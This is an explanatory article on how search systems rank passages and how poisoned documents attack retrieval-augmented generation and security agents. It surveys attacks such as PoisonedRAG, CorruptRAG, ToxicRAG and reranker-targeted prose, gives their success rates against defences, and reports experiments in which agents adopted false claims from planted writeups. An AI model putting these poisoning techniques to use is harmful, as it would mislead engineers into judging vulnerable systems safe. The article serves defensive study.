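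score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) / [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / avgdl)]

D is the chunk, Q is the query, and the sum runs over the words q in the query. f(q, D) is the number of times q occurs in the chunk, |D| is the chunk's length, and avgdl is the average chunk length in the collection. The operator chooses the constants k₁ and b, often around 1.2 to 2 for k₁ and 0.5 to 0.8 for b.

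IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. A common version is

IDF(q) = ln[(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)],

where N is the number of chunks in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Take a collection of 8,651 chunks. If three contain the name "Quillserve", its weight is about 7.8. If 4,000 contain "server", its weight is about 0.15, so one match on the product name counts as much as roughly 50 matches on ordinary words like that.

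The rest of the formula limits the value of repetition. With k₁ at 1.2 and a chunk of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two multiply it by 1.38 and ten by 1.96. The factor never reaches 2.2, however often the word appears. The formula also favors shorter chunks. With b at 0.75, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1.26 in a chunk half the average length and by 0.71 in one twice the average. A short page that sticks to one vulnerability therefore has an advantage over a long advisory that covers several.

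### Scoring by meaning

Keyword search fails when the page and the question use different words. An engineer might ask whether an attacker can "take over" a server, while the advisory refers to "remote code execution". Vector search can still match them. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) explains that an embedding model places queries and passages in the same space, and that the system ranks passages by how close they are to the query.

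The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the product of their lengths, so only direction counts. If the query is (3, 4) and a passage is (4, 3), the top line is 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A passage at (6, 8) points in the same direction as the query and scores 1, while one at (−4, 3) is at a right angle to it and scores 0. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

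The direction of a passage's vector mostly reflects its topic. "A guard in Quillserve blocks this attack by default" and "No guard in Quillserve blocks this attack by default" have the same topic and almost the same words. Their vectors are likely to be close, and their BM25 scores for the engineer's question would be nearly identical.

### Identifiers and version numbers

Fitting a passage into one vector loses some of its detail. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes this as a weakness with rare names and serial numbers, where vector search can return passages about the right subject but the wrong item. *Dense Retrievers Can Fail on Simple Queries* (2025) found that embeddings sometimes missed passages that contained the exact words of the query, while BM25 found them. BM25 did far worse on abstract queries.

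Embedding models have particular trouble with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 models averaged 54% on a test of numerical details where guessing would give 50%, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit whole numbers. The test didn't cover vulnerabilities, but these models seem likely to miss a one-digit difference between two CVE identifiers, whereas a keyword index treats the identifiers as different strings.

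Security questions are full of such strings, including CVE numbers, function names, file paths, error codes and versions. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) shows how much they can matter, using questions that name a CVE to search for the vendor's release note that superseded the original disclosure. BM25 scored 0.641 when only the top five results counted, and two embedding models scored 0.132 and 0.069. The larger embedding model did worse because it had a stronger tendency to match questions phrased like vulnerability reports to other vulnerability reports, which are written differently from release notes. The collection made the task especially hard, since 2,000 of its 2,318 documents were synthetic CVE disclosures added as distractors, but the problem is realistic because a page that corrects an old claim may look very little like the question.

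*HackerSignal* (2026) reports contrary results. It tested how well systems could match advisories, exploits and code fixes to the right CVE in a collection of 340,000 entries. It scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 when the right entry comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on, then averages across queries. BM25 scored 0.636 and the embedding models 0.682 to 0.714. About a quarter of the queries contained the correct CVE number, but removing the numbers changed no system's score by more than 0.004.

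The queries may explain the difference. A whole advisory gives a search system many other words to match, while an agent's query might be just a CVE number and a few words. *HackerSignal* also found large differences between types of text. A combined keyword and vector system scored 0.95 on GitHub advisories but only 0.29 on entries from ExploitDB, an archive of exploits. One embedding model scored 0.46 on the ExploitDB entries. So keyword search works best when the query and the right page share a distinctive string, and is less reliable for matching a loosely described exploit to its vulnerability.

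Version numbers are harder to match than CVE numbers. Many keyword indexes split text at punctuation, which can turn 4.2.5 into a 4, a 2 and a 5 that match many unrelated pages. And if the company runs Quillserve 4.2.5 but the advisory covers "all versions before 4.2.7", the number the engineer typed never appears in the advisory, so a stranger's page that mentions 4.2.5 would match better.

### Merging the two lists

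Since the two kinds of search fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results. Their scores aren't comparable, because a cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and a BM25 score can be 20 or more. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed ignoring the scores and using only the positions:

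RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d in each list)

The constant 60 limits the influence of a single first-place ranking. First place is worth 1/61 and second place 1/62, a difference of less than 2%, whereas first place would be worth twice as much as second without the constant. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study that merged the results of 30 search configurations. Average precision, a standard measure of ranking quality, was 0.2072 with the constant at 0, 0.2145 at 60 and 0.2098 at 500, compared with 0.2016 for the best single configuration. The exact constant therefore mattered little. The search toolkit documented in PyTerrier's *Result Fusion* still uses 60 by default.

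In an example of reciprocal rank fusion, three pages discuss the invented Quillserve flaw. The stranger's writeup ranks first in keyword search because it uses the words an engineer would type. The vendor's terse advisory ranks fourth in keyword search but first in vector search.

| Page | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Calculation | Merged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned writeup | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 | 0.0325 |
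| Vendor advisory | 4 | 1 | 1/64 + 1/61 | 0.0320 |
| Honest writeup | 2 | 5 | 1/62 + 1/65 | 0.0315 |

The poisoned writeup ranks first overall, although no step checked whether it was true. Each page is first in one list, but in the other the writeup is second and the advisory is fourth, so the writeup scores higher whatever the constant is. If the vendor had used more of the engineer's wording and the advisory had come second by keyword, the two pages would have tied.

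The formula also rewards pages that appear in both lists. A page that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other scores 1/61, or 0.0164, slightly less than a page ranked 61st in both. Favoring pages that appear in both lists is usually sensible, since two different methods have rated them relevant. But both methods score the same text, so their agreement is no evidence that the text is accurate.

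Some systems combine the scores themselves. *VulTriage* (2026), a tool for detecting vulnerabilities in code, uses

α × (cosine similarity) + (1 − α) × (keyword score),

with α between 0 and 1. This preserves differences that ranks hide. If the advisory's cosine similarity were 0.90 and the poisoned writeup's 0.60, reciprocal rank fusion would see only first and second place, while a weighted sum could put the advisory well ahead. The drawback is that the operator has to put the two scores on a comparable scale and choose α. Neither method takes account of who published the page unless the operator adds a weight for the source.

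### What a reranker adds

The embedding model computes a passage's vector when the page enters the index, before any query arrives. This makes the search fast, but the same vector has to serve every possible query. A reranker processes the query and the passage together. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reranker can therefore relate each word of the query to each word of the passage, which allows a much finer judgement than comparing two vectors. It could detect, for example, that a passage mentions Quillserve and default settings but discusses a different flaw.

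The reranker can't score texts in advance because each score depends on the query. It has to process each pair of query and text separately. If one pair took 5 milliseconds, scoring all 340,000 entries in the *HackerSignal* collection in sequence would take about 28 minutes, while scoring 150 candidates would take less than a second. Systems can score pairs in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total computation. So the retriever makes a shortlist and the reranker sorts it. Anthropic passed 150 chunks to a reranker and kept 20, which reduced the share of relevant chunks missing from the final 20 from 2.9% to 1.9%.

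Mu and colleagues describe a shift towards late interaction, a compromise used in models such as ColBERT. These models store a vector for each token of a passage, so they can compare passages with a query in detail without processing each pair from scratch.

A reranker only sorts the shortlist it receives, so it can't recover the vendor's release note if the note was left out. It also still scores relevance, so even a good reranker could put the false writeup first without anyone trying to manipulate its score. The engineer wants to know whether the default settings are exploitable. The stranger's sentence about a guard that is "active by default" answers that question directly, while the advisory might only list affected versions.

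### Why a new vulnerability has few competing pages

Ranking matters most when more chunks match a query than the system passes to the model. For a flaw as well known as Log4Shell, hundreds of chunks may match, and a poisoned page has to outrank most of them to reach the context. Two days after the Quillserve disclosure, these three pages may be the only ones about the flaw. If the system passes on 20 chunks, as Anthropic's did, all three pages will probably be included, and ranking mostly determines the order in which the model reads them.

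Accurate writeups take time to appear, as they did with React2Shell, because an honest analyst needs to build a test server and get the exploit working. Someone writing a false account can skip that work. Park and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes for each of their poisoned writeups.

They call it an "information monopoly" when the poisoned page is the only substantial source on a point. A recent disclosure is one cause, and language can be another. Some of their test challenges came from Dreamhack, a site whose challenges people mostly discuss in Korean, so there was little English material to contradict a false English writeup. A monopoly can also exist on a single detail. The collection might hold 50 accurate pages about Quillserve and none that mention the supposed guard, because honest authors rarely write about features that don't exist.

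### A fixed index compared with live search

CRAKEN's library of writeups is a fixed index, so a page that an attacker publishes today can't enter it until someone rebuilds it. The operator can also inspect the whole collection, run the same query twice and get the same results, and delete every chunk of a bad page. But the library contains nothing about vulnerabilities disclosed since it was last built.

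An agent that searches the live web can find an advisory published yesterday or a false page published an hour ago. The operator has no complete list of what the agent might read. A site owner can change a page between visits, or serve different text to an agent than to a person. Searches also leak information to outsiders, since a search engine that receives a query about a particular Quillserve version can infer that somebody is probably running it.

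When a site removes a bad page, a live agent stops finding it once the search engine drops it from its results, although copies elsewhere may remain. A fixed index keeps its own copy until the next refresh. If the index is refreshed weekly and each refresh deletes pages that have disappeared, the copy lasts up to seven more days, and three and a half on average. A collector that only adds new pages will keep the bad one indefinitely, and so will a library that was built once and never updated. Corrections to a page are delayed in the same way.

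Deleting the page may not be enough in either case. If the agent has summarized the page in its notes or in a report that the company later indexes, the false claim can remain after the page and its index entry are gone.

Agents often get better results by rewriting their own queries, and Shao and colleagues credit CRAKEN's retries with about a third of the retrieval process's successes. But whichever collection an agent searches, every new query is also another chance to retrieve a bad page. If one search had a 20% chance of finding the poisoned writeup, five independent searches would have a 67% chance of finding it at least once. Real rewrites resemble one another, so the increase would usually be smaller.

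CRAKEN stops searching when a hint passes its final test, which checks whether the hint answers the query. A false page with a clear answer passes and ends the search, while a vague but accurate page may fail and trigger another. In Shao and colleagues' runs, 95.2% of the hints that agreed with their sources also passed this test, so it rarely triggered another search.

An agent that tries to check the claim can still be misled. Suppose it reads about the guard in Quillserve and searches for the guard's name. The stranger made that name up, so it appears only in the poisoned writeup and any copies. BM25 gives the name a very high weight because it is rare, so the poisoned page ranks at the top, and the agent could mistake this for confirmation. Searching for the vendor's documentation on default settings would be a better check, because it doesn't depend on a word that only the attacker has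 used.

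## How poisoned documents reach the top results, and what filters catch

The invented writeup about Quillserve topped its merged ranking although its author did nothing to influence the scores. An attacker who writes with the search system in mind can score higher. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly with trivia questions, whose answers are easy to mark right or wrong, and have tested several filters against the same attacks. In these experiments, the most reliable protection was plenty of unpoisoned passages on the same point, which often don't exist for a newly disclosed vulnerability.

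### PoisonedRAG's two conditions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, started this line of work. Their attacker chooses some questions and a wrong answer for each, then adds a few texts to the collection without being able to read it or query the model. The attacker tries to maximise

success = (1/M) × Σ 1[LLM(Qᵢ, Top_k(Qᵢ, D′)) = Rᵢ].

M is the number of target questions, Qᵢ is one of them, and Rᵢ is the answer the attacker wants for it. D′ is the collection with the poisoned texts added, and Top_k picks the k passages that rank highest for the question. The expression in square brackets counts as 1 when the model answers Rᵢ and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the attack success rate.

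An outsider can't directly solve the problem of finding text that makes the system give a chosen answer, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions. The poisoned text must rank among the top k results (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the chosen answer when it reads that text alone (the generation condition). They reasoned that text that misleads a model by itself will probably still mislead it alongside other passages.

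A poisoned text must match the question well enough to be retrieved and also lead the model to the false answer. These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it very well but gives the model no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore combines a passage that states the false answer with wording that resembles the question. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses a copy of the question as that wording. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and uses them to improve the match.

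The main test used 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. The collection had 2.7 million passages, and the attacker added five short texts per question. The black-box attack succeeded 97% of the time when Google's PaLM 2 generated the answers. It succeeded 99% of the time on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and 91% on MS-MARCO, which uses Bing searches. When Zou and colleagues repeated the Natural Questions test on a collection of 21 million passages, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time, so the larger collection gave almost no added protection.

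Simpler attacks on Natural Questions showed that retrieval and control of the model's output both matter. Copies of the question alone filled the top results but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 3% of the time. Texts optimised only to control the model's output never reached the top five. False statements without the copied question succeeded 69% of the time, and the retriever found only about half of those texts. On HotpotQA, plain false statements succeeded every time, so false prose needs no special wording when it matches the topic closely enough.

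The 97% success rate comes from a setup that strongly favoured the attacker. The system passed five passages to the model, and on average 4.8 were poisoned. When Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages on HotpotQA, so that about a tenth were poisoned, success fell to 41%. Success also fell when they attacked an agent that could search repeatedly, to 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS-MARCO. One possible reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, which may not match the question the attacker prepared for.

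### One document instead of five

PoisonedRAG places five texts on the same question, which takes effort and may attract attention. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, checked 50 Natural Questions queries and found that most had fewer than three passages supporting the right answer among the top five, so PoisonedRAG's texts outnumber them.

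CorruptRAG uses one poisoned text per question. The text describes the correct answer as out of date and presents the attacker's answer as the latest finding, which gives the model a reason to discount the accurate passages retrieved with it. One version uses a fixed template, and another uses a language model to rewrite the template as ordinary prose. With GPT-4o-mini generating the answers, the template version succeeded 97% of the time and the rewritten version 95%, compared with 69% for black-box PoisonedRAG limited to one text. With GPT-4o, the rates were 89%, 85% and 52%, respectively.

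The attacker must know the correct answer to dismiss it, but can easily find it once an advisory is public. The approach also suits security material. Vendors' release notes do supersede earlier disclosures, so a sentence calling an older analysis obsolete would not look strange in a writeup.

*ToxicRAG* turns the bare claim into a story that describes what people used to believe, the made-up events that overturned that belief, and the institutions that supposedly accept the new answer. The attack succeeded 61% to 91% of the time across three question sets and four small models, and no other single-document attack in the comparison did better.

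The setup made retrieval unusually easy, though. For Natural Questions, the index held only 115 to 127 clean passages and 100 poisoned documents, so nearly half of it was poisoned. Each result also comes from a single run. The comparison still helps separate the two conditions. With Llama 3 8B as the reader, PoisonedRAG ranked a poisoned document first for 90% of questions but succeeded only 32% of the time, while ToxicRAG did so for 47% of questions and succeeded 88% of the time. A poisoned document that reaches the context in third place can still change the answer if it gives a reason to disregard the clean passages.

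### Questions the attacker cannot predict

PoisonedRAG, CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG all assume that the attacker knows the question, but *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) does not. Its attacker takes one genuine document, such as a medical guideline, and changes chosen facts while keeping the style. The attacker then generates questions that readers from novices to experts might ask, and works some of them naturally into the text. The attacker revises the document using other models in place of the victim's retriever and language model.

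Chen and colleagues used the real user questions only for testing. They report that MIRAGE outperformed earlier attacks on three collections of long, specialised documents. They also criticise the usual tests, because production systems tend to hold long, dense documents unlike those in Natural Questions.

An attacker targeting Quillserve would have less to guess, since most queries will include the product's name or the CVE number. The attacker mainly wouldn't know which detail the engineer will ask about. A copy of a good writeup with one sentence changed would match most of those queries, and MIRAGE builds its documents in much the same way.

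### What a reranker stops

The PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG results above come from systems without a reranker. Yang and colleagues found that adding one changes the results a great deal. They used 500 Natural Questions queries, with five poisoned documents for each. The retriever fetched 100 candidates, and a reranker, either MiniLM or ELECTRA, picked five for Llama3-8B to read. They had tuned both rerankers on 1,000 separate examples without poisoned text.

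The table gives attack success rates. Its last two rows are attacks that Yang and colleagues wrote to suit a reranker.

| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Plain false statement | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
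| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Prose written for rerankers | 91.8% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| The same, with altered characters | 82.2% | 72.2% | 71.0% |

The CorruptRAG template fell furthest, from 85.8% to 3.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute such falls to the reranker processing the question and passage together, which lets it give a low score to text where a copied question fits poorly with the rest.

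Before reranking, Yang and colleagues appended the question to every candidate passage, poisoned or not. This removes the advantage an attacker normally gains by copying the question into a poisoned text. Any operator could easily do the same. But the results don't separate the effect of this step from the effect of the reranker, so a reranker used without it may stop fewer attacks.

The plain false statement's success rate fell the least, from 37.0% to 27.6% with MiniLM. After reranking, it succeeded about as often as the rewritten CorruptRAG text and not much less often than black-box PoisonedRAG. The reranker seems to have removed most of the advantage of the other attacks' special wording. The stranger's writeup about Quillserve is also ordinary false prose, so a reranker would probably do little against it.

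### Why direct, confident prose ranks well

A reranker learns from examples which passages to rank highly. Yang and colleagues trained theirs with passages that answered a question as positive examples, and irrelevant passages that the retriever had found for the same question as negative examples. A model trained this way learns to recognise what an answer looks like, but it doesn't learn to tell true answers from false ones, because the training set contains no convincing false answers.

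Yang and colleagues identify four qualities that raise a passage's score: answering the question at once, sounding authoritative, giving supporting context and staying on the subject. Good technical writing has the same qualities, so an operator can't penalise them without losing useful pages. A vendor's advisory may do badly on all four if it covers several flaws and puts the affected versions in a table. Vendors could improve their ranking by stating in one plain sentence whether the default settings are exposed.

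Poisoned prose with these qualities succeeded 63.0% of the time against MiniLM on Natural Questions, and writing it required no access to the reranker. A stronger version reached 72.2% by changing about five characters in a text of roughly 400. The attacker needs the reranker's parameters to choose those changes, which Yang and colleagues consider realistic because many rerankers are small public models. With one poisoned document per question, the stronger version still succeeded 58.6% of the time on Natural Questions and 31.6% on MS-MARCO.

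The altered characters matter less if the attacker chose them using a different reranker from the one the system uses. Yang and colleagues report that the attack transfers well between rerankers, but their figures suggest that this is mainly due to the prose. The table below compares the two versions under this condition.

| Question set and reranker attacked | Prose alone | With characters altered for the other reranker |
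|---|---|---|
| MS-MARCO, MiniLM | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| MS-MARCO, ELECTRA | 51.2% | 51.4% |
| HotpotQA, MiniLM | 73.2% | 70.6% |
| HotpotQA, ELECTRA | 67.4% | 65.8% |

The alterations gained almost nothing in any of these cases, and they leave visible damage. Yang and colleagues call the altered texts natural and readable, but their printed examples have several garbled words within a sentence or two. The clean prose version is therefore the greater concern, because it needs no technical access and has no misspellings that would expose it.

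Even this attack succeeded less often when it competed with more legitimate passages. On Natural Questions, the clean prose succeeded 76.4% of the time when the retriever passed 40 candidates to the reranker, and 63.0% when it passed 100. Replacing the vector retriever with BM25 keyword search reduced success to 40.8%, but that reduction may not carry over to security queries, where an attacker can easily include the rare strings that BM25 weights heavily.

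### Filters that look for suspicious text

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp[−(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)],

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token before seeing it. A perplexity of 32 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Strings of random characters score very high, so a filter can remove texts above some threshold.

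Fluent poison doesn't stand out enough for a perplexity filter to work. Yang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 55.5 for their clean poisoned prose and 31.7 for honest passages from Natural Questions, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. A threshold low enough to catch most of the poison would also remove many honest passages. They didn't report a perplexity test of the version with garbled words, which might be easier to catch. In a security collection, the filter could remove many honest writeups because they are full of memory addresses, encoded data and code that may be hard for a model to predict.

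When Zou and colleagues filtered out exact duplicates, PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions stayed at 97% because a language model had worded each poisoned text differently. The same filter would have removed exact copies of the fake React2Shell exploit, but not edited copies.

Another defence paraphrases the user's question before searching, so that a text written to match the original wording matches less well. In Zou and colleagues' test, this lowered the figure for black-box PoisonedRAG from 97% to 87%. In Yang and colleagues' test, it lowered the figure for the clean prose from 63.0% to 53.0% and for the altered version from 72.2% to 63.8%. A paraphrase of a security question would have to keep the CVE number and product name, so it would probably disturb the match even less.

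Language models asked to spot poisoned text catch planted instructions much more reliably than false claims, as Rai also found with a specially trained detector. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, such a detector caught 95% of planted instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG texts. In the CorruptRAG tests, it flagged 20% of clean texts, twice the rate for poisoned ones.

### Filters that compare the passages

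RobustRAG and TrustRAG both use the relationships among retrieved passages. RobustRAG takes a vote among groups of passages. TrustRAG clusters passages by similarity and removes suspicious clusters, because several texts written to push the same answer tend to resemble each other. It does this before checking anything against the model's own knowledge.

Yang and colleagues added each defence to the system with the MiniLM reranker.

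| Attack | No added defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain false statement | 27.6% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 34.8% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 27.2% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
| Prose written for rerankers | 63.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% |
| The same, with altered characters | 72.2% | 69.2% | 48.0% |
| Minutes per 100 questions | 3.4 | 25.3 | 16.8 |

RobustRAG barely affected the two strongest attacks, probably because its vote protects the answer only when most passages are unpoisoned, and here most were usually poisoned. Of the five passages that reached the model, an average of 4.2 were poisoned in the attack with altered characters and 2.8 in the one with clean prose.

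TrustRAG did better but didn't fully restore accuracy. Against the strongest attack, it raised the share of correct answers from 10.4% to 26.0%, compared with 37.4% without an attack. Its clustering step should also be less useful against a single poisoned document, which has no near-copies to be grouped with. Yang and colleagues tested it with five documents per question, so their results don't show how much less useful it is.

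Both defences are slow. On Yang and colleagues' hardware, the time per question rose from about 2 seconds to 15 with RobustRAG and 10 with TrustRAG. An agent that searched 50 times during a task would wait about 13 minutes with RobustRAG or 8 with TrustRAG, instead of less than 2. The delay might be acceptable for a report someone will read the next day, but it would be a nuisance during an incident.

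### How general these results are

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison with the same lead author as CorruptRAG. It tested 13 attacks against seven defences on five question sets and two expanded versions of each, which added more passages supporting the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini usually answered the questions.

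On the original Natural Questions, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 62% of the time, well below the 97% that Zou and colleagues reported. Zhang, Xin and colleagues think the change of model is the likely reason. Paraphrasing the question left the success rate at 62%, and a perplexity filter reduced it only to 60%, so those two defences seem to work poorly in general.

The additional honest passages had a much larger effect.

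| Attack on Natural Questions | Original | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Expanding the collection helped mostly by crowding poisoned texts out of the top five results. PoisonedRAG's texts took 4.8 of the five places in the original collection, 2.4 in the medium expansion and about one in the large expansion. The poisoned texts that remained also had to compete with passages that contradicted them. The rewritten CorruptRAG text held up best, still succeeding 44% of the time on the largest version of MS-MARCO.

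Retrieving more passages does little to counter poisoning if few of them contain the right answer. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 30 on the original Natural Questions, most attacks stayed effective. Most queries brought up only one passage with the right answer, so the extra passages were largely irrelevant. In the CorruptRAG study, Zhang, Chen and colleagues tried adding correct knowledge as a defence. This cut the success rate of black-box PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14% according to their results table, though they write 1% in the text. CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time.

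TrustRAG performed far better in the benchmark than in Yang and colleagues' experiment. In the benchmark, it reduced the success rate of every attack that sought a particular wrong answer on Natural Questions to between 3% and 6%. Yang and colleagues designed stronger attacks, but that doesn't explain the whole difference, because black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded 5% of the time against TrustRAG in the benchmark and 21.8% in their test. TrustRAG relies partly on what the reader model learned in training, so a likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini, used in the benchmark, learned more trivia than Llama3-8B, used by Yang and colleagues. If so, TrustRAG would be much weaker against poisoned text about a vulnerability that became public after the model was trained.

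RobustRAG also did better in the benchmark, cutting the share of attacker-chosen answers from 62% to 31% for PoisonedRAG and from 88% to 26% for the rewritten CorruptRAG text. But the system using it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Some of the 13 attacks only try to make the system refuse to answer, and these are easier to stop. On Natural Questions, three such attacks succeeded between 59% and 87% of the time with no defence, and at most 8% of the time with AstuteRAG, which has the model reconcile the passages with its own knowledge. A refusal is also easier for an engineer to notice than a confident wrong answer.

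### From trivia questions to new vulnerabilities

Small models explain only part of the success rates. Yang and colleagues' system answered just 33.4% of the Natural Questions queries correctly without an attack or a reranker, and a model that is wrong so often is probably easy to mislead. When they replaced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the success rate of their clean prose fell from 67.8% to 46.8%. Larger models were still vulnerable in the benchmark, where the CorruptRAG template succeeded 82% to 91% of the time across ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to current systems.

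In some ways, poisoning is harder when a system answers trivia questions than when it answers security questions. A model may already know who played a part in a 1995 film and use that knowledge to reject a false passage, but it has no such knowledge of a new security flaw. Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that a system called FLARE resisted poisoning well because it skips retrieval when the model doesn't need it. A security agent can't skip retrieval when the answer exists only in new pages.

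Other features of these tests favour the attacker. Most assume the attacker knows the exact question, and several insert five short texts written for that question alone. A real writeup is long, and the indexer may separate the false sentence from the paragraphs that make the page rank well. In the benchmark, attacks were less effective in conversations where the system rewrote each question before searching, as security agents often do.

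The number of accurate passages on the disputed point probably matters more than any of this. Natural Questions has millions of passages, but for most of its questions the system finds only one with the right answer, and attacks succeed easily. Most attacks fail on the expanded collections, which supply several. Log4Shell resembles an expanded collection, at least for the questions that many people have written about. When a false page is the only one that covers a point, as with the guard in Quillserve, the system is more vulnerable than with the original Natural Questions, because there is no contradicting passage for voting or clustering to use.

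ToxicRAG's tiny index comes closer to this situation, though not by design. It held little more than one relevant clean passage per question, and one poisoned document was usually enough for the attack to succeed. But the models answering the questions were small and could use only the retrieved passages. A security agent can also inspect the program or try the exploit on a test server, and whether it does so depends partly on how convincing the writeup is.

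## When security agents believe false claims in a writeup

Park and colleagues tested whether security agents would act on writeups similar to the stranger's page about Quillserve. The agents tended to reject false claims that conflicted with code they could read or facts they knew well. When they had neither to check a claim against, they nearly always based their plans on it.

### How the experiment worked

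The agent searched its library of 8,651 writeups by keyword and vector, and ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. Park and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro.

The tests used 11 real CVEs and 11 CTF challenges about common web flaws, such as one that lets an attacker make a server fetch an address of their choice. A few practice labs with many public walkthroughs served as controls. Each poisoned writeup centered on one false claim, usually about something outside the code the agent was examining, such as how a library or browser behaves.

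Park and colleagues gave the agent these pages in two ways. In the first, which they call oracle retrieval, they put the poisoned writeup directly into the context with the challenge files. In the second, the end-to-end test, they added the writeup to a private copy of the library and let the agent search, read and use its tools as normal, so the page had to rank well before it could do any harm.

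Both tests use the poison adoption rate, which counts an agent only if its strategy depends on the false claim. An agent that mentions the claim but sticks to a correct plan isn't counted. This is stricter than checking the answer for false statements, but deciding what a strategy depends on takes some judgement.

### Three ways the agent went wrong

The successful attacks fell into three groups. In a false negative, the agent dismisses a real flaw. The writeup says that this type of flaw exists but gives a practical reason why nobody could exploit it here, as the stranger does with the guard in Quillserve. In target deflection, the agent abandons the real flaw for one that doesn't exist or leads nowhere. In reasoning corruption, the agent looks for the right kind of flaw but reasons wrongly about how to exploit it.

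Park and colleagues list the outcomes for nine of the challenges. Four were false negatives, three were deflections and two were corrupted reasoning. A false negative is probably the worst for the engineer at the company, because the agent reports that the server is safe and stops. The other two outcomes at least produce an attack that fails, but an engineer could also take that failure as a sign that the server is safe, as Davidson feared would happen with the broken React2Shell exploits.

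On these nine challenges, with no competing writeup available, Claude adopted all five claims it was tested on, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini each adopted all nine. The models differed only in style: Claude wrote longer justifications, GPT-5.3 produced more concrete scripts, and Gemini sounded more certain. Park and colleagues chose which challenges to include, so the 23 adoptions don't mean that agents accept every false claim. Across all 11 challenges, the agents rejected some claims even when they were given the page directly, and Opus 4.6 rejected some that Opus 4 had accepted.

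Letting the agent search didn't protect it much. In the successful end-to-end attacks, the poisoned writeup ranked at or near the top of the results. When an attack failed, the agent had often found the page, read it and rejected it. Park and colleagues describe these runs through examples and give no overall end-to-end success rate, so an operator can't use the experiment to estimate how often such an attack would succeed.

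Whether an agent believes a false claim can depend on what other evidence it finds. In the challenge labelled dh-47, the poisoned writeup made a false claim about how the database program SQLite records changes. All three model families adopted the claim when given the page directly. In the end-to-end test, the agent retrieved the same page but rejected the claim after finding code in the challenge that contradicted it. In dh-75, the false claim was about how a standard system library interprets certain network addresses. Nothing in the challenge files settled that question, and the agent adopted the claim in both tests.

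It isn't clear why dh-47 fooled the models when they received the page directly, since they were also given challenge files in that test. Perhaps an agent with tools examines the code more closely than a model that receives everything at once. If so, tests that provide the page directly would overstate the danger of claims like this one.

### Results for real vulnerabilities

Challenges are puzzles, so Park and colleagues also tried the attack on 11 real CVEs, using Opus 4.6. Three were well known before the model's training data ended, and eight became public afterwards. In every case, the false claim concerned a protection that would supposedly stop the exploit.

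| Software | Supposed protection | Known before training ended? | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins | Input-cleaning function | Yes | 0% |
| Log4j (Log4Shell) | Sandboxing by the Java runtime | Yes | 0% |
| Spring | Guard on a Java language feature | Yes | 0% |
| Redis | Guard in memory clean-up | No | 0% |
| React (React2Shell) | Check against forged requests | No | 100% |
| SharePoint | Guard on incoming data objects | No | 100% |
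| n8n | Isolation of user code | No | 100% |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | Request authenticator | No | 100% |
| Windows Server Update Services | Safe handling of data objects | No | 100% |
| OpenSSL | Detection of overwritten memory | No | 100% |
| Apache Tika | Hardened document parser | No | 100% |

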